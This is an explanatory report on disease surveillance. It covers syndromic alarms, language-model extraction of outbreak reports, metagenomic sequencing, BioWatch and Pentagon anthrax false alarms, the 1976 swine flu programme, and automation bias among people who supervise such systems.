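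Lazer and his colleagues partly blamed changes to Google's search service, which had begun suggesting further searches to people who looked up symptoms. The same amount of flu could therefore produce more flu searches. Google could have corrected much of the drift by regularly recalibrating against the CDC's slower figures, and Lazer's team found that the two sources together did better than either alone. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

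Hospital data can drift in the same way, though usually less. Morbey and colleagues note that patients behave differently once an outbreak is in the news, and that lockdown advice and new diagnostic codes can change the counts during a pandemic. An algorithm cannot distinguish these changes from a change in illness, so staff have to keep checking its output against a slower but more reliable source, such as laboratory results.

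### Using machine learning to sort alarms

Machine learning could also help by sorting alarms after an ordinary algorithm has raised them. Lake and colleagues tried this with England's 67,505 alarms, training several models to predict whether staff had decided to issue an alert, keep monitoring or do nothing. The simplest, a naive Bayes classifier, did best. It estimates how often each feature of an alarm, such as its size or region, occurs with each decision, and combines those frequencies as though the features were independent.

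The classifier correctly identified 51.5% of the alarms for which staff had issued an alert. When the researchers combined "alert" and "monitor" into one category, it identified 82.6% of the alarms in that category. If staff had relied on it to decide which alarms to discard, they would have missed about one in six of those that warranted an alert or monitoring.

Even that score relied on human work, because 13 of the classifier's 25 features came from the staff's assessment, including the scores they gave and whether an analyst had called in a consultant epidemiologist. The software was partly predicting the last step of a human judgement from the earlier ones, so the result does not show how well it would sort raw alarms. Lake and colleagues proposed the classifier as decision support and stressed that specialist input is important.

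A larger or newer model might find patterns that this one missed, but it would be trained on the same two years of records, which contain only about 70 important alarms. The records also reflect what an epidemiologist decided at the time, which may have been wrong. A model that copied those decisions perfectly would save a great deal of staff time but also copy any mistakes.

### Situational awareness and reassurance

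Many people who run these systems would object that such studies judge them by the wrong standard. Morbey and colleagues write that syndromic surveillance began as early warning of bioterrorism, but that health services increasingly use it for reassurance and situational awareness, meaning following the effects of an event that officials already know about. *Redefining syndromic surveillance* also argues that the data are valuable for following the course of an outbreak as well as for first detecting it.

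In Samoff and colleagues' survey of 44 public health staff in North Carolina, 15% of local staff had used the data to investigate an outbreak of their own choosing, and 41% had used them during the 2009 flu pandemic. Among state staff, the figures were 31% and 59%. People may overstate their use of a system in an interview, and using the data does not necessarily prevent illness. Balter and colleagues were unsure how much illness New York's data had prevented. Once the health department knew that norovirus had arrived, it could do little more than remind schools and nurseries about handwashing and keeping sick children at home.

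The argument also supports collecting the data more than it supports automatic alarms. During a known epidemic, officials need an up-to-date graph of visits by age and area, and a graph does not require an algorithm to decide when a count is unusual. A department could keep the graphs, switch off most of the alarms and lose little of this benefit.

The absence of an alarm is reassuring only to the extent that the system detects outbreaks. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance of an outbreak of the kind simulated in Seattle. If the best of the six methods raises no alarm, the chance falls only to about 1 in 100, because that method misses nearly half of such outbreaks. New York's software did worse with localised stomach illness, giving either no signal or an uninformative one during all 49 known outbreaks.

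The absence of an alarm is much stronger evidence against a large outbreak than against a small one. New York's officials used the system to check that the city as a whole had no excess of acute illness after the 2001 anthrax letters and during the 2004 Republican convention. In Colón-González and colleagues' simulations, England's system consistently detected national flu epidemics. Officials can therefore use these data to say that there is no citywide wave of illness, but not to rule out a smaller outbreak.

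In 2004, CDC wrote that the usefulness of syndromic surveillance for early detection "has not been established". Field studies since then have not changed that, but they have mostly looked at illnesses that doctors notice and report. The strongest case that syndromic surveillance could detect an outbreak before doctors do comes from Milwaukee, where the parasite Cryptosporidium contaminated the water supply in 1993. Most people with mild diarrhoea never saw a doctor, and doctors seldom ordered the right test. The health department learned of the outbreak from reports of widespread absence from work and school and a jump in sales of diarrhoea medicine. Balter and colleagues cite later analyses which suggest that such data would have shown waterborne outbreaks weeks before anyone noticed them. However, those analysts knew when and where to look, and New York had no waterborne outbreak to test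 whether its staff would have picked out the signal among all the others.

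## Evaluations of AI tools that read outbreak reports and genetic data

The Milwaukee health department learned of the city's 1993 outbreak from reports that people were missing work and school. Event-based surveillance looks for reports of that kind. *EventEpi* (Abbood, Ullrich and colleagues, 2020) cites a WHO estimate that informal sources reveal about 60% of outbreaks. Teams at WHO and at Germany's public health institute sifted articles by hand to find such reports, discussed which ones mattered and typed the key facts into a database.

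Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do much of this work. Researchers have mostly tested how accurately the models read, which is easier to measure than whether health officials act sooner as a result.

### From a report to a record

*An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts outbreak records from WHO's Disease Outbreak News, a series of more than 3,000 reports that began in 1996. Each record is a table row giving the disease, country, date and numbers of cases and deaths. Most of the team works at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

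Every day the software collects new reports and gives each one to three language models, with instructions that list the facts to extract and require "None" for anything the text leaves out. From a report on Nipah virus in India, one model extracted 15 cases, 13 deaths and the date 19 May 2018, which matched the text. The software then takes a majority vote on each fact. If the models return 15, 17 and 15 cases, the record shows 15. Because "dengue" and "breakbone fever" are names for the same disease, the software groups synonyms before it counts the votes.

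Voting removes errors only when the models make different ones. Two of the three models here are versions of the same small model, Mistral 7B. If both inherited a weakness from it, they would outvote the third model, which is ten times larger. Long reports add another risk because the models summarise any report of more than about 6,000 words before extracting the facts, so a figure left out of the summary will also be missing from the record.

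Disease Outbreak News is also an easy source, much less messy than news articles, because WHO has already selected and written up the events. The system therefore organises known outbreaks and does not discover new ones.

### Where errors enter

Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues, in *Media-Derived Epidemic Intelligence for Avian Influenza*, tested a language model on European news about bird flu. They collected 85,381 articles from 28 countries, covering January 2021 to January 2026. The model discarded about half of them as irrelevant, such as recipes and market prices, and extracted details from the rest. One expert read a random sample of 400 articles and recorded the correct answers for comparison:

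| What the model had to identify | Precision (share of its answers that were right) | Recall (share of the right answers that it found) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the article was relevant | 80% | 90% |
| Country | 92% | 83% |
| Date of the event, to within a day | 92% | 83% |
| Type of event | 67% | 67% |
| Species | 66% | 58% |
| City or region | 73% | 52% |

Precision is the same as positive predictive value, and recall is the same as sensitivity. If the 80% precision for relevance held across the whole collection, about 8,700 of the 43,416 articles the model kept were unrelated to an outbreak.

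The paper's sample record seems to be misclassified. It lists a wild-bird warning in Grimaud, in the south of France, dated 1 January 2023, but the model's summary describes an article about bird flu raising the price of feed for a local animal charity. Nothing in the summary suggests that any bird in Grimaud was ill. The instructions allowed only three types of event: trouble among wild birds, an outbreak on a farm, or a change of policy. This prevents the model from inventing categories, but it also forces an article about feed prices into one that does not fit. The researchers deliberately left out human infections, so the system has no category for the bird flu news that would worry a health department most.

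Other designers try to keep the model from inventing facts by controlling what it reads. *ARIES* (2026) proposes a group of cooperating AI agents that work only on outbreak questions and retrieve current documents before they answer. This should help when a model would otherwise fill a gap from memory, but it would not have helped with Grimaud, where the model already had the article.

Places were the hardest detail to extract, and the model found the correct city or region only about half the time. An alert that names the right country but not the district doesn't tell a vet where to go. If the errors in country, date and place were independent, the model would find all three for just over a third of the relevant articles. The true share is probably higher, since an article that is vague about one detail is likely to be vague about the others, but it cannot be much above half. Only one expert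 checked the sample, so it is unknown how often two experts would have disagreed, particularly about the type of event.

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested an AI agent that lists the outbreaks in scientific papers. For Lassa fever, the agent found every outbreak on the reference list, and 83% of the outbreaks it listed were correct. For Zika, it found 45%, and only 49% of those it listed were correct. A likely reason is that Zika spread through dozens of countries in 2015 and 2016, and papers can describe that as one epidemic, as one outbreak per country or as hundreds of local ones. An agent that merges or splits events differently from the reference list scores lower even if it reads every sentence correctly. Officials face the same problem when they use such a list to judge whether an outbreak is new.

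Duplicate reports make an event look better supported than it is. Paudyal and colleagues removed articles that shared a web address, but this doesn't catch two newspapers reporting the same infected farm, because their addresses differ. If ten papers reprint one agency story, software that counts articles will count ten confirmations. Official data also contain duplicates, and France's 160,917 raw bird flu records described only 3,024 separate outbreaks. *Analysing outbreak signals, 2013–2024* notes that existing outbreak feeds can overwhelm readers with duplicates and purely local events. At the Amsterdam hospital that produced the study, senior physicians choose what goes into the weekly alerts.

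Coverage also varies by language. EPIWATCH, an AI system that scans public reports and social media, added search terms in Nigerian Pidgin. According to *Early Detection and Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Nigeria*, it then logged 112 outbreak reports in March 2024, compared with a median of 27 for March in 2018 to 2023. The study compared only before and after, so some of the rise may reflect more disease or more online news in 2024. The baseline also looks wrong, because it gives a median of 29 reports for Lassa fever alone, and the median for all diseases cannot be lower than that. Still, the software had probably been missing a lot, since millions of Nigerians use Pidgin every day.

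Language also affects scoring. In the bird flu study, recall for species rose from 40% to 58% when the researchers added French and German synonyms to the list of accepted answers, even though the model's output had not changed. An evaluation that accepts only English terms will therefore understate what a model can do in other languages. The European Union's disease agency, ECDC, is preparing a multilingual platform for event-based surveillance, Epi+, which nine countries will pilot in 2027. ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026) reports that 40 national epidemiologists and technical experts trained on it in Rome in November.

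### Speed, lead time and prediction

The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (28 August 2026) reported that exploratory research had shown AI can help bring together scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. It concluded that human oversight remains essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. A month earlier, the Centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives* had described several prototypes that extract outbreak information, including some built on data from EIOS, the WHO system. It listed problems with them, including invented content, reasoning that nobody can inspect and slowness to absorb new knowledge.

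That slowness matters most for a new disease. Its name won't be in a dictionary of synonyms or in the training data of a model built before the disease existed. The first reports will use a phrase like "pneumonia of unknown cause", which also describes many ordinary cases still awaiting test results.

The evidence that these tools save time is mixed, although speed is easier to demonstrate than their other advantages. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* describes a randomised trial at a Japanese infectious disease centre in 2025. Five experienced reviewers extracted data from papers about mpox, taking an average of 27.5 minutes with summaries from OpenAI's o3 model and 34.5 minutes without. The trial had only 20 tasks, so the difference could have been chance. The estimated saving was 7.9 minutes, with a plausible range from 1.5 minutes lost to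 17.3 minutes saved. A reviewer who checks a summary properly has to open the paper anyway, which limits the saving.

All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Today's models are much stronger and will probably make fewer reading errors, so the accuracy figures above are best read as minimums. Stronger models still will not correct a newspaper report that names the wrong town or find an outbreak that nobody has written about.

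Paudyal and colleagues write that dates from the news came 13 to 14 days before official notifications to the world animal health database. These are the dates when the articles said the events happened, not the dates when the articles were published. They matched the onset dates in the official records, which therefore also came about two weeks before the notifications. By this measure, an article published a day after the notification would still count as early. To measure useful warning, researchers would have to compare the notification date with the date the first accurate article appeared.

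The team also tested whether news could predict official outbreaks. Its models scored 0.63 for France and 0.70 for Germany, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A score of 0.70 means that, given one case with an outbreak and one without, the model assigns the higher risk to the case with the outbreak 70% of the time. For German districts, a simple statistical model scored 0.77 and more complex ones scored 0.64. Paudyal and colleagues concluded that the size of the area, the base rate and the phase of the epidemic mattered more than the choice of model. These scores are too low to justify restrictions on farms, but they might help a vet decide which district to call first.

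### Did AI spot COVID-19 first?

*AI-driven epidemic intelligence*, a review of such systems, repeats a well-known claim that BlueDot, a Canadian company, detected COVID-19 before public health agencies raised alarms. The claim is true only if "raised alarms" means "published a notice".

BlueDot alerted its customers on 31 December 2019, after its own epidemiologists had reviewed the software's findings. On the same day, Wuhan's health commission published a statement about a cluster of pneumonia cases, and WHO's office in China noticed it. EIOS also found a report of the cluster that day. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and published its first Disease Outbreak News report on the cluster on 5 January. CDC issued a travel notice on 6 January. BlueDot's alert therefore came five or six days before the WHO and CDC notices, but WHO had known about the cluster since 31 December.

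HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, sent an alert late on 30 December. It rated the event three out of five for seriousness, and the Associated Press later reported that HealthMap's researchers took days to recognise the event's importance. About half an hour after that alert, ProMED, an email service moderated by human experts, sent a more detailed one. ProMED's editor had started work on it hours earlier, after a contact wrote to her.

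All of these systems depended on people in Wuhan. Doctors had noticed unusual patients, laboratories had tested samples, and a notice from the city's health authority had leaked online. Software that reads the news cannot detect an outbreak before the first public text about it appears.

Governments and WHO varied far more in how long they took to act than in when they were warned. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, after a health official read an online post about the cluster. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. A few extra days of warning greatly helped a government that was ready to act, but made almost no difference to one that waited a month.

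The success should also be judged against the alerts that came to nothing. A fair evaluation would count every cluster of unexplained pneumonia that these systems flagged in, say, the five years before COVID-19, and examine how an official could have distinguished the COVID-19 cluster from the others. BlueDot's more distinctive contribution may have been using airline data to predict which cities the disease would probably reach next, so that officials knew where to look.

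### Reading genetic material from wastewater and air

Genetic sequencing could warn of an outbreak before anyone writes about it, or even before a doctor notices it. One sample of sewage, or of the air in a building or aircraft, can cover many people. Unlike PCR, metagenomic sequencing does not require choosing the target organisms in advance. Software compares the resulting fragments of genetic code with databases of known organisms. Fragments from a new virus would match nothing in the databases, or match only loosely.

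The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI sorts those fragments. A detection model trained on months of earlier samples picks a few hundred unusual sequences out of billions a day. Another model predicts the shape of the protein each one encodes, and an AI agent runs further checks and dismisses most of them as harmless. One protein closely resembles haemagglutinin, which influenza viruses use to enter cells, so the agent passes it to a person for urgent review. DHS's prize competition is for algorithms that do a similar job.

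An unfamiliar genetic sequence is weak evidence of danger because most microbes are unfamiliar. Sewage and city air are full of uncatalogued bacteria and viruses that infect only bacteria. A sequence fragment also leaves out most of what an official needs to know: whether the organism is alive, whether it infects people and whether it makes them ill. Resemblance to a known pathogen can mislead too, as BioWatch's detections of harmless bacteria showed. Similarly, many of the influenza viruses that carry haemagglutinin circulate in birds and seldom infect people.

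As an invented example, suppose the software flags 300 sequences a day and the AI agent correctly dismisses 99% of them. Reviewers then receive three a day, or about 1,100 a year. If a dangerous new pathogen appears once a decade and the system always finds it, about 1 in 11,000 of the sequences they review will be from that pathogen.

Following a sequence over time greatly improves those odds. A harmless microbe may turn up once or rise and fall with the weather, whereas a spreading virus should appear in more samples each week and in more places. Staff can also use the sequence to design a PCR test and look for the organism in patients. Both steps take time, so sequencing has the same trade-off between certainty and speed as syndromic surveillance.

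The published successes so far mostly concern known viruses. In the winter of 2021–22, CDC's traveller programme, which takes nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at US airports, found two new forms of the Omicron variant of COVID-19, one 7 days and the other 43 days before any other US report. That is good evidence that sampling travellers can give early warning, but staff knew which virus they were looking for. IFP cites a 2025 demonstration by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit of finding novel threats in complex wastewater data, but still wants the unit to fund new methods because developers often built the existing ones for smaller datasets, such as samples from individual patients.

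### The case for a national network

IFP wants the US government to build a metagenomic surveillance network within two to three years and spend up to $100 million a year on it. CDC would receive $80 million of that: $44 million for swabs from travellers, $10 million for aircraft wastewater and $26 million for patients' samples that test negative for known diseases. CDC already collects such samples, but IFP says the agency's funding is restricted to tests for particular pathogens. The data would be public within a day of sequencing.

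The proposed network is modeled on weather radar. The government built the radars and published the data, and private companies then produced better forecasts than the government could have made alone. IFP expects an early warning to prevent hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a warning prevented $200 billion in damage, the network would pay for itself even if that happened only once in 2,000 years. It would cost slightly more per year than BioWatch did in 2015 and would look for far more than a short list of agents.

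That calculation assumes that governments act on the warning, and many did not in January 2020. It also leaves out the cost of false alarms, and a single needless closure of a major airport could cost a large part of a year's budget.

The comparison with weather also has a weakness, because forecasters can check their predictions and algorithms every day, while dangerous new pathogens are so rare that developers would get almost no such feedback on the network's main purpose, detecting them. Developers could test the software on seasonal viruses, much as natural outbreaks are used to test syndromic surveillance, but recognising flu does not test whether software can detect a pathogen nobody has seen.

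If the data were public, outside researchers could find threats that CDC had missed, but they could also raise false alarms before CDC had checked the findings. Samples from people contain human DNA. IFP wants laboratories to remove it before they publish, under guidance that the health department has not yet written.

Another objection is that a new network would compete for funding with the existing wastewater programme, which already struggles to pay for tracking its current diseases. IFP's budget covers sampling, sequencing, data storage and software. Its scenario stops when a person receives the flagged sequence, and the proposal does not specify who that person is, how many sequences they could judge a day or whom they would call. In North Carolina, staff managed to review only a quarter of the signals from emergency departments, and they could at least phone a hospital about those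 patients.

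## Human decisions after an alarm

BioWatch officials know who receives a positive result and whom that person should call. They have followed this routine for more than twenty years, so the program is a good case for studying what people contribute between a laboratory result and a drastic action.

### The calls after a positive result

According to Smole's *The BioWatch Program* (2014), the laboratory's director or a deputy reviews the test data before anyone declares a BioWatch Actionable Result. They check that the control samples gave the expected results, that nobody contaminated the filter and that the chemicals worked. If they have doubts, they can ask CDC or DHS for a second opinion. By signing off, the director takes professional responsibility for the result.

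The local FBI coordinator learns of the alarm early, and within two hours the advisory committee, or its key members, should be on a conference call. The chair, usually a public health official, works through a DHS script that covers the organism, the number of positive collectors, the signal strength and the recent weather. Members add what they know about threats, whether the organism lives in the area, and whether doctors or vets have seen the disease. They can ask national laboratories to model where a release might have come from, but that takes six to eight hours, so the results usually aren't ready for the first call.

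Most decisions on Smole's list are about getting more evidence. The committee may send a team to take samples, have filters changed more often, or watch emergency visits for a particular disease. It also decides whether to ask for federal help and what to tell the public. The national call, which can include DHS, CDC, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, follows immediately. Growing an organism from the new samples, to show that it is alive, takes another 24 to 72 hours.

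Cities handle BioWatch alarms differently. At a 2013 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Public Health's Perspective on the Role of BioWatch in the Decision-Making Process* (2014), David Persse of Houston said that he has an hour to gather information and arrange the local call. He asks for his colleagues' views and then decides himself. In Chicago the mayor has the final authority to declare an event. The San Francisco Bay Area's committee uses a written scale to rate how likely a release is. It rates a release as unlikely if the signal is weak, comes from only one collector, and involves a bacterium that has turned up there before. Signals from several collectors, an outbreak among people or animals, or a credible threat raise the rating.

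Officials at the workshop objected to a detector that reports only a red or green light. Smole wrote that a laboratory director could not judge such a result without seeing the controls, the settings and the detector's history. Public health laboratories had no precedent for accepting a test that ran unattended elsewhere. The closest was the Postal Service's detection system, whose positives a laboratory must retest before they count as confirmed. Umair Shah, who ran public health in the county around Houston, compared acting on an automatic result to ordering a double mastectomy because of one spot on a mammogram. The objection to automating the judgment is fair, but a program that put the weather, the local history and the animal cases on one page would save Persse much of his hour.

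### Alarms that officials disregarded

On the closing day of the 2008 Democratic National Convention in Denver, BioWatch signalled tularaemia, a potentially fatal bacterial disease, at the convention site. Barack Obama was due to accept the presidential nomination there that day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security faulted for BioWatch biological defense system*, state health officials decided after six hours of discussion and further tests that the alert was wrong, and let the speech go ahead on time.

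In Washington in 2005, BioWatch detected the same bacterium the day after an anti-war protest on the National Mall. The Los Angeles Times later reported that officials considered closing the Mall but decided against it. Further tests pointed to naturally occurring germs, according to the Associated Press (2011). If the alarm had been real, closing the Mall would have protected only later visitors, and officials would still have had to find and treat the protesters, who had already gone home.

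The newspaper also lists alarms around the 2004 Super Bowl in Houston and the 2006 baseball playoffs, which officials disregarded too. None of BioWatch's 149 alarms up to 2014 was an attack, so every decision to disregard one was correct. But a committee that dismissed every alarm without discussion would also have been right every time. The cases show that people can stop a false alarm from closing a city, but they provide no evidence that those people would recognise a real one.

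Most of these alarms were also for one familiar bacterium, and officials had learned to expect its harmless relatives. According to a table in the National Academies' *BioWatch and Enhanced National Biosurveillance Resources*, the response to an anthrax alarm may differ from past experience. Some decisions already required strong evidence. In 2011, CDC scientists told White House aides that they would not release emergency medicines on a BioWatch alert alone.

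Persse and Smole both valued BioWatch for the working relationships it created among local, state and federal officials, a benefit that does not depend on the accuracy of the alarms. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the DHS office in charge of BioWatch until 2025, made the same argument in The Hill. Seattle officials had told her that the BioWatch committees were the only setting in which public health and public safety leaders met regularly. She added that this group was the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States and credited the relationships, since BioWatch was not looking for that virus. She was defending her former office, but the point is plausible.

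### The Pentagon mail alarm of 2005

On Friday 11 March 2005, a private laboratory told the Pentagon's mail-screening contractor that one of four swabs from Thursday's mail had tested positive for anthrax. GAO's *Mail Security* (2006) reports that the contractor's director asked for more tests and told nobody at the Pentagon all weekend, although the contract required the company to tell the Pentagon immediately and keep the mail locked up until a negative result arrived. Early on Monday he told a supervisor that Wednesday's mail was clear. The supervisor thought he meant Thursday's mail too, and released it. By the time the laboratory reported a second positive at about 9:10, staff had begun delivering the suspect mail around the building.

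Pentagon police closed the delivery building and evacuated most of the people in it. That afternoon, Defense Department health officials gave about 889 employees a three-day course of antibiotics. FBI agents, who arrived at about one o'clock, already suspected a false alarm. Airborne anthrax spores spread widely, so the agents would have expected all four swabs to be positive. Friday's mail, screened in the same place, had also tested negative.

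The health officials made their decision without the other agencies. One of them said he had conferred with the director of CDC and that she had agreed. She said he had called to tell her about a decision already made, and that she knew too little about the laboratory's reliability to advise him. When the agencies finally held a joint call at about five o'clock, the Defense Department could not explain what tests the laboratory had run. A later review found that the laboratory's methods differed from CDC's.

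Meanwhile, an alarm sounded on a cabinet that staff used for opening mail at an office complex five miles away, which had received some of the Pentagon's mail. The staff had just received an urgent phone call about the mail and assumed that the cabinet had detected anthrax. The cabinet could not detect anthrax, and the alarm meant only that its airflow was blocked. The mail room had trained its staff on the cabinet once, in 2001, and some had since left. Emergency crews closed the complex and decontaminated 45 people, who received antibiotics the next day.

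The Postal Service suspended work at two sites and gave antibiotics to more than 160 of its workers. CDC recommended this partly because the Defense Department had already begun treating its employees. In all, more than 1,000 people took antibiotics. By Wednesday evening, further tests had shown no anthrax. Officials thought contamination inside the private laboratory had probably caused the positive results.

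The decision to hand out the drugs is easier to defend than the rest of the response. The officials remembered 2001, when they thought medical decisions had come too late, and a three-day course can be stopped. In *The Department of Defense Can Improve Its Response*, a RAND review that the department commissioned, Kelly, Tanielian and colleagues (2009) accepted that these could be called good decisions under the circumstances, but said a rehearsed plan would have worked much better. They advised the department to prepare for a period of ambiguity.

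GAO objected that there had been time to consult the FBI. The technicians who had screened the mail needed medicine quickly, but hardly anyone else could have been exposed before Monday morning. Symptoms of inhaled anthrax typically take four to six days to appear, and an approved laboratory can produce a preliminary result in two hours.

The incident began with human mistakes. One person delayed reporting a positive result, and another misunderstood a conversation. A lock that opened only when a negative result arrived would have kept the mail where it was. The Defense Department's new procedure instead added more people, requiring three organisations to confirm a negative result before anyone released the mail.

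### The swine flu programme of 1976

The largest mistaken response involved no automation. In 1976 two army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with what looked like flu. Sencer and Millar write in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the virus resembled the one then thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had been infected. Some experts thought that 50 to 60 million Americans might catch it.

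In 1976 the US government decided to vaccinate the country against swine flu and, according to CDC, reached nearly 43 million people in ten weeks. The pandemic never came, and the Los Angeles Times' *Swine flu 'debacle' of 1976 is recalled* reports a total of about 200 cases and one death from the virus. More than 500 people are thought to have developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, after the vaccine, and 25 of them died. That is about one case for every 86,000 people vaccinated, and some of these cases would have occurred without the vaccine. CDC describes the added risk as slight, but even a slight risk harms many people when a government vaccinates 43 million.

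The virus was real, so this was a false alarm only in the sense that the threatened pandemic did not arrive. Acting on it was not obviously foolish, because even a small chance of a pandemic expected to infect tens of millions of people justifies a great deal of preparation. But making a vaccine and injecting it are separate decisions, and only the injections were irreversible. Officials could have stored the doses and waited for signs of a wider outbreak, at the risk of starting too late. They had months to decide, far longer than any BioWatch committee would have, and still made the mistake.

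### What a mistaken action costs

The disruption in 2005 was modest. The Pentagon's delivery building stayed shut from Monday to Friday, most of the office complex until Thursday, and the postal operation until Wednesday. A transport system would be much harder to reopen. John Plante, who managed emergency planning for Chicago's transit authority, told the 2013 workshop that its plan assumed staff would have to inspect all 1,200 railcars after a release. Even checking an alarm causes disruption. Colin Stimmler, who directed New York's BioWatch programme, said the public can see teams in protective suits collecting samples in a station from the start.

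Side effects are the best-documented harm of treating people after an alarm, because of the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign. They depend on the treatment and on how many people get it, so a three-day course for 889 people is hardly comparable to a vaccine for 43 million. None of the cases here used up enough medicine to leave a city short, so the wasted stockpiles that officials fear are still hypothetical.

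Persse called credibility the only currency that public health has. There is some evidence that it was damaged in 1976, when the government had agreed to protect manufacturers against claims over the vaccine. CDC says this led people to believe that something was wrong with it. None of these cases shows whether residents would ignore a later evacuation order. The clearest sign that people discount later alarms is the refusal of CDC officials to release medicine based on a BioWatch alarm alone.

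Past mistakes can also push people to act faster. The Pentagon's doctors moved fast in 2005 because they thought others had moved too slowly in 2001. Stimmler said that overreacting would have huge economic and political effects, and that doing nothing in a real attack would have even bigger effects on health.

### What an hour of deliberation costs

Automating a decision makes sense only if deliberation does harm, and models of anthrax attacks give an idea of how much harm delay can do. In the Wein and Craft model that GAO cited, more people died when detection was fast and distribution of medicine was slow than when detection was slow and distribution was fast. GAO argued that a city that moves money from distribution to detection could end up with more deaths.

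*Predicting Hospital Surge after a Large-Scale Anthrax Attack* (Hupert, Wattson and colleagues, 2009) modelled the daily progression of people from exposure to illness while staff handed out antibiotics at a steady rate. In the model, each day's delay in starting distribution, beyond the second, put on average another 5.2% to 6.5% of the exposed population in hospital. Each extra day spent finishing the distribution added only 2.4% to 2.9%. The paper also reported that other models, including Wein and Craft's, support the conclusion that a late start does more damage than a slow campaign.

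Both findings can be true. If staff work at a steady rate, a day's delay at the start makes everyone wait a day longer, while an extra day at the end makes the average person wait half a day longer. Wein and Craft's two cases then look like this:

| | Medicine starts | Distribution takes | Average person treated | Last person treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast detection, slow distribution | day 2 | 10 days | day 7 | day 12 |
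| Slow detection, fast distribution | day 5 | 2 days | day 6 | day 7 |

The slow campaign does worse because it takes eight days longer, although each extra day does less harm than a day's delay in starting. Hupert and colleagues' averages also imply this result. Eight extra days of distribution would hospitalize roughly another 19% to 23% of the exposed population, compared with 16% to 20% for a three-day delay in starting. These estimates extrapolate a long way from those averages, so the small difference deserves little weight.

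The same model helps explain why Sandia found little difference between detection in 4 hours and in 36 for slow-acting diseases. If medicine starts on day two, distribution takes two days and the antibiotics work perfectly, only about 4% of the exposed people would still fall ill because of the delay. Few people develop anthrax in the first days after exposure, so speeding up an already prompt response can save only some of that 4%. Delays later in the first week cause many more illnesses.

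This gives a rough estimate of the harm a committee's delay could do. With 100,000 people exposed, each day of delay adds an average of 5,200 to 6,500 hospital admissions, so Denver's six hours would add 1,300 to 1,600. That is probably an overestimate for a delay in the first two days. If the alarm has only a 1 in 2,400 chance of being real, as for a single alarm in the invented network, six hours adds less than one expected admission, which is far better than giving 100,000 people drugs they do not need. If the chance were one in ten, the same six hours would add 130 to 160 expected admissions, and a committee should hurry. US planning standards don't measure the time spent deciding. CDC asks large cities to be able to hand out medicine within 48 hours of the decision to do so, and a city could meet that target however long it took to decide.

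Delays matter far more when people are still entering the contaminated area. Stimmler said that New York's system took 9.6 to 37 hours to detect a release, which makes it useful for deciding whom to treat. A detector that took two to four hours could help prevent exposure. Sandia estimated that 250 to 1,750 subway cars enter one large New York terminal in five hours, depending on the time and date. A two-hour wait for a conference call could therefore let in 100 to 700 more cars. Smole also argued for speed in transport systems, because exposed passengers soon become difficult to identify. Faster detection also helps with diseases that develop quickly, if a treatment exists.

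These estimates all assume that the system detected the attack. Sandia made the same assumption in much of its work on lives saved, and GAO warned that ignoring this assumption would exaggerate the benefit.

### Experiments on people who supervise machines

BioWatch committees receive laboratory results that people have produced and signed. If software did that work, the committees would be supervising a machine, and experiments in medicine suggest that people supervise machines less well than hoped.

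Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

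Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 44 such doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. The group whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%, while the group given sound advice scored 85%.

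People can also stop looking for problems that an automated system doesn't flag. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a simulated flying task in which students had gauges that were always right. Some also had an automated aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid missed an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, while students who had only the gauges noticed the same events 97% of the time. In biosurveillance, the equivalent would be a health department that gives less attention to doctors' phone calls because its dashboard shows no alarm.

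The evidence on loss of skill is more recent and more limited. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of six percentage points is large, but the comparison was not randomised, and other changes in patients or workload could explain some of it.

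Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to alarms as they receive more of them. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder during the same patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They did not grow steadily less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, which suggests that repetition and clutter mattered more than weariness. In a laboratory study of students by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Someone who treated biological alarms that way would almost never respond, because almost all of them are false.

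These results apply better to some biosurveillance decisions than to others. A radiologist works alone and makes one judgement after another, while an advisory committee has several members, a couple of hours and the option of another test. Group discussion and independent evidence should make it easier for the committee to reject a wrong result. Over-reliance on automation is a greater danger for an analyst who reviews flagged genetic sequences every day, or for an epidemiologist with a hundred alarms to check.

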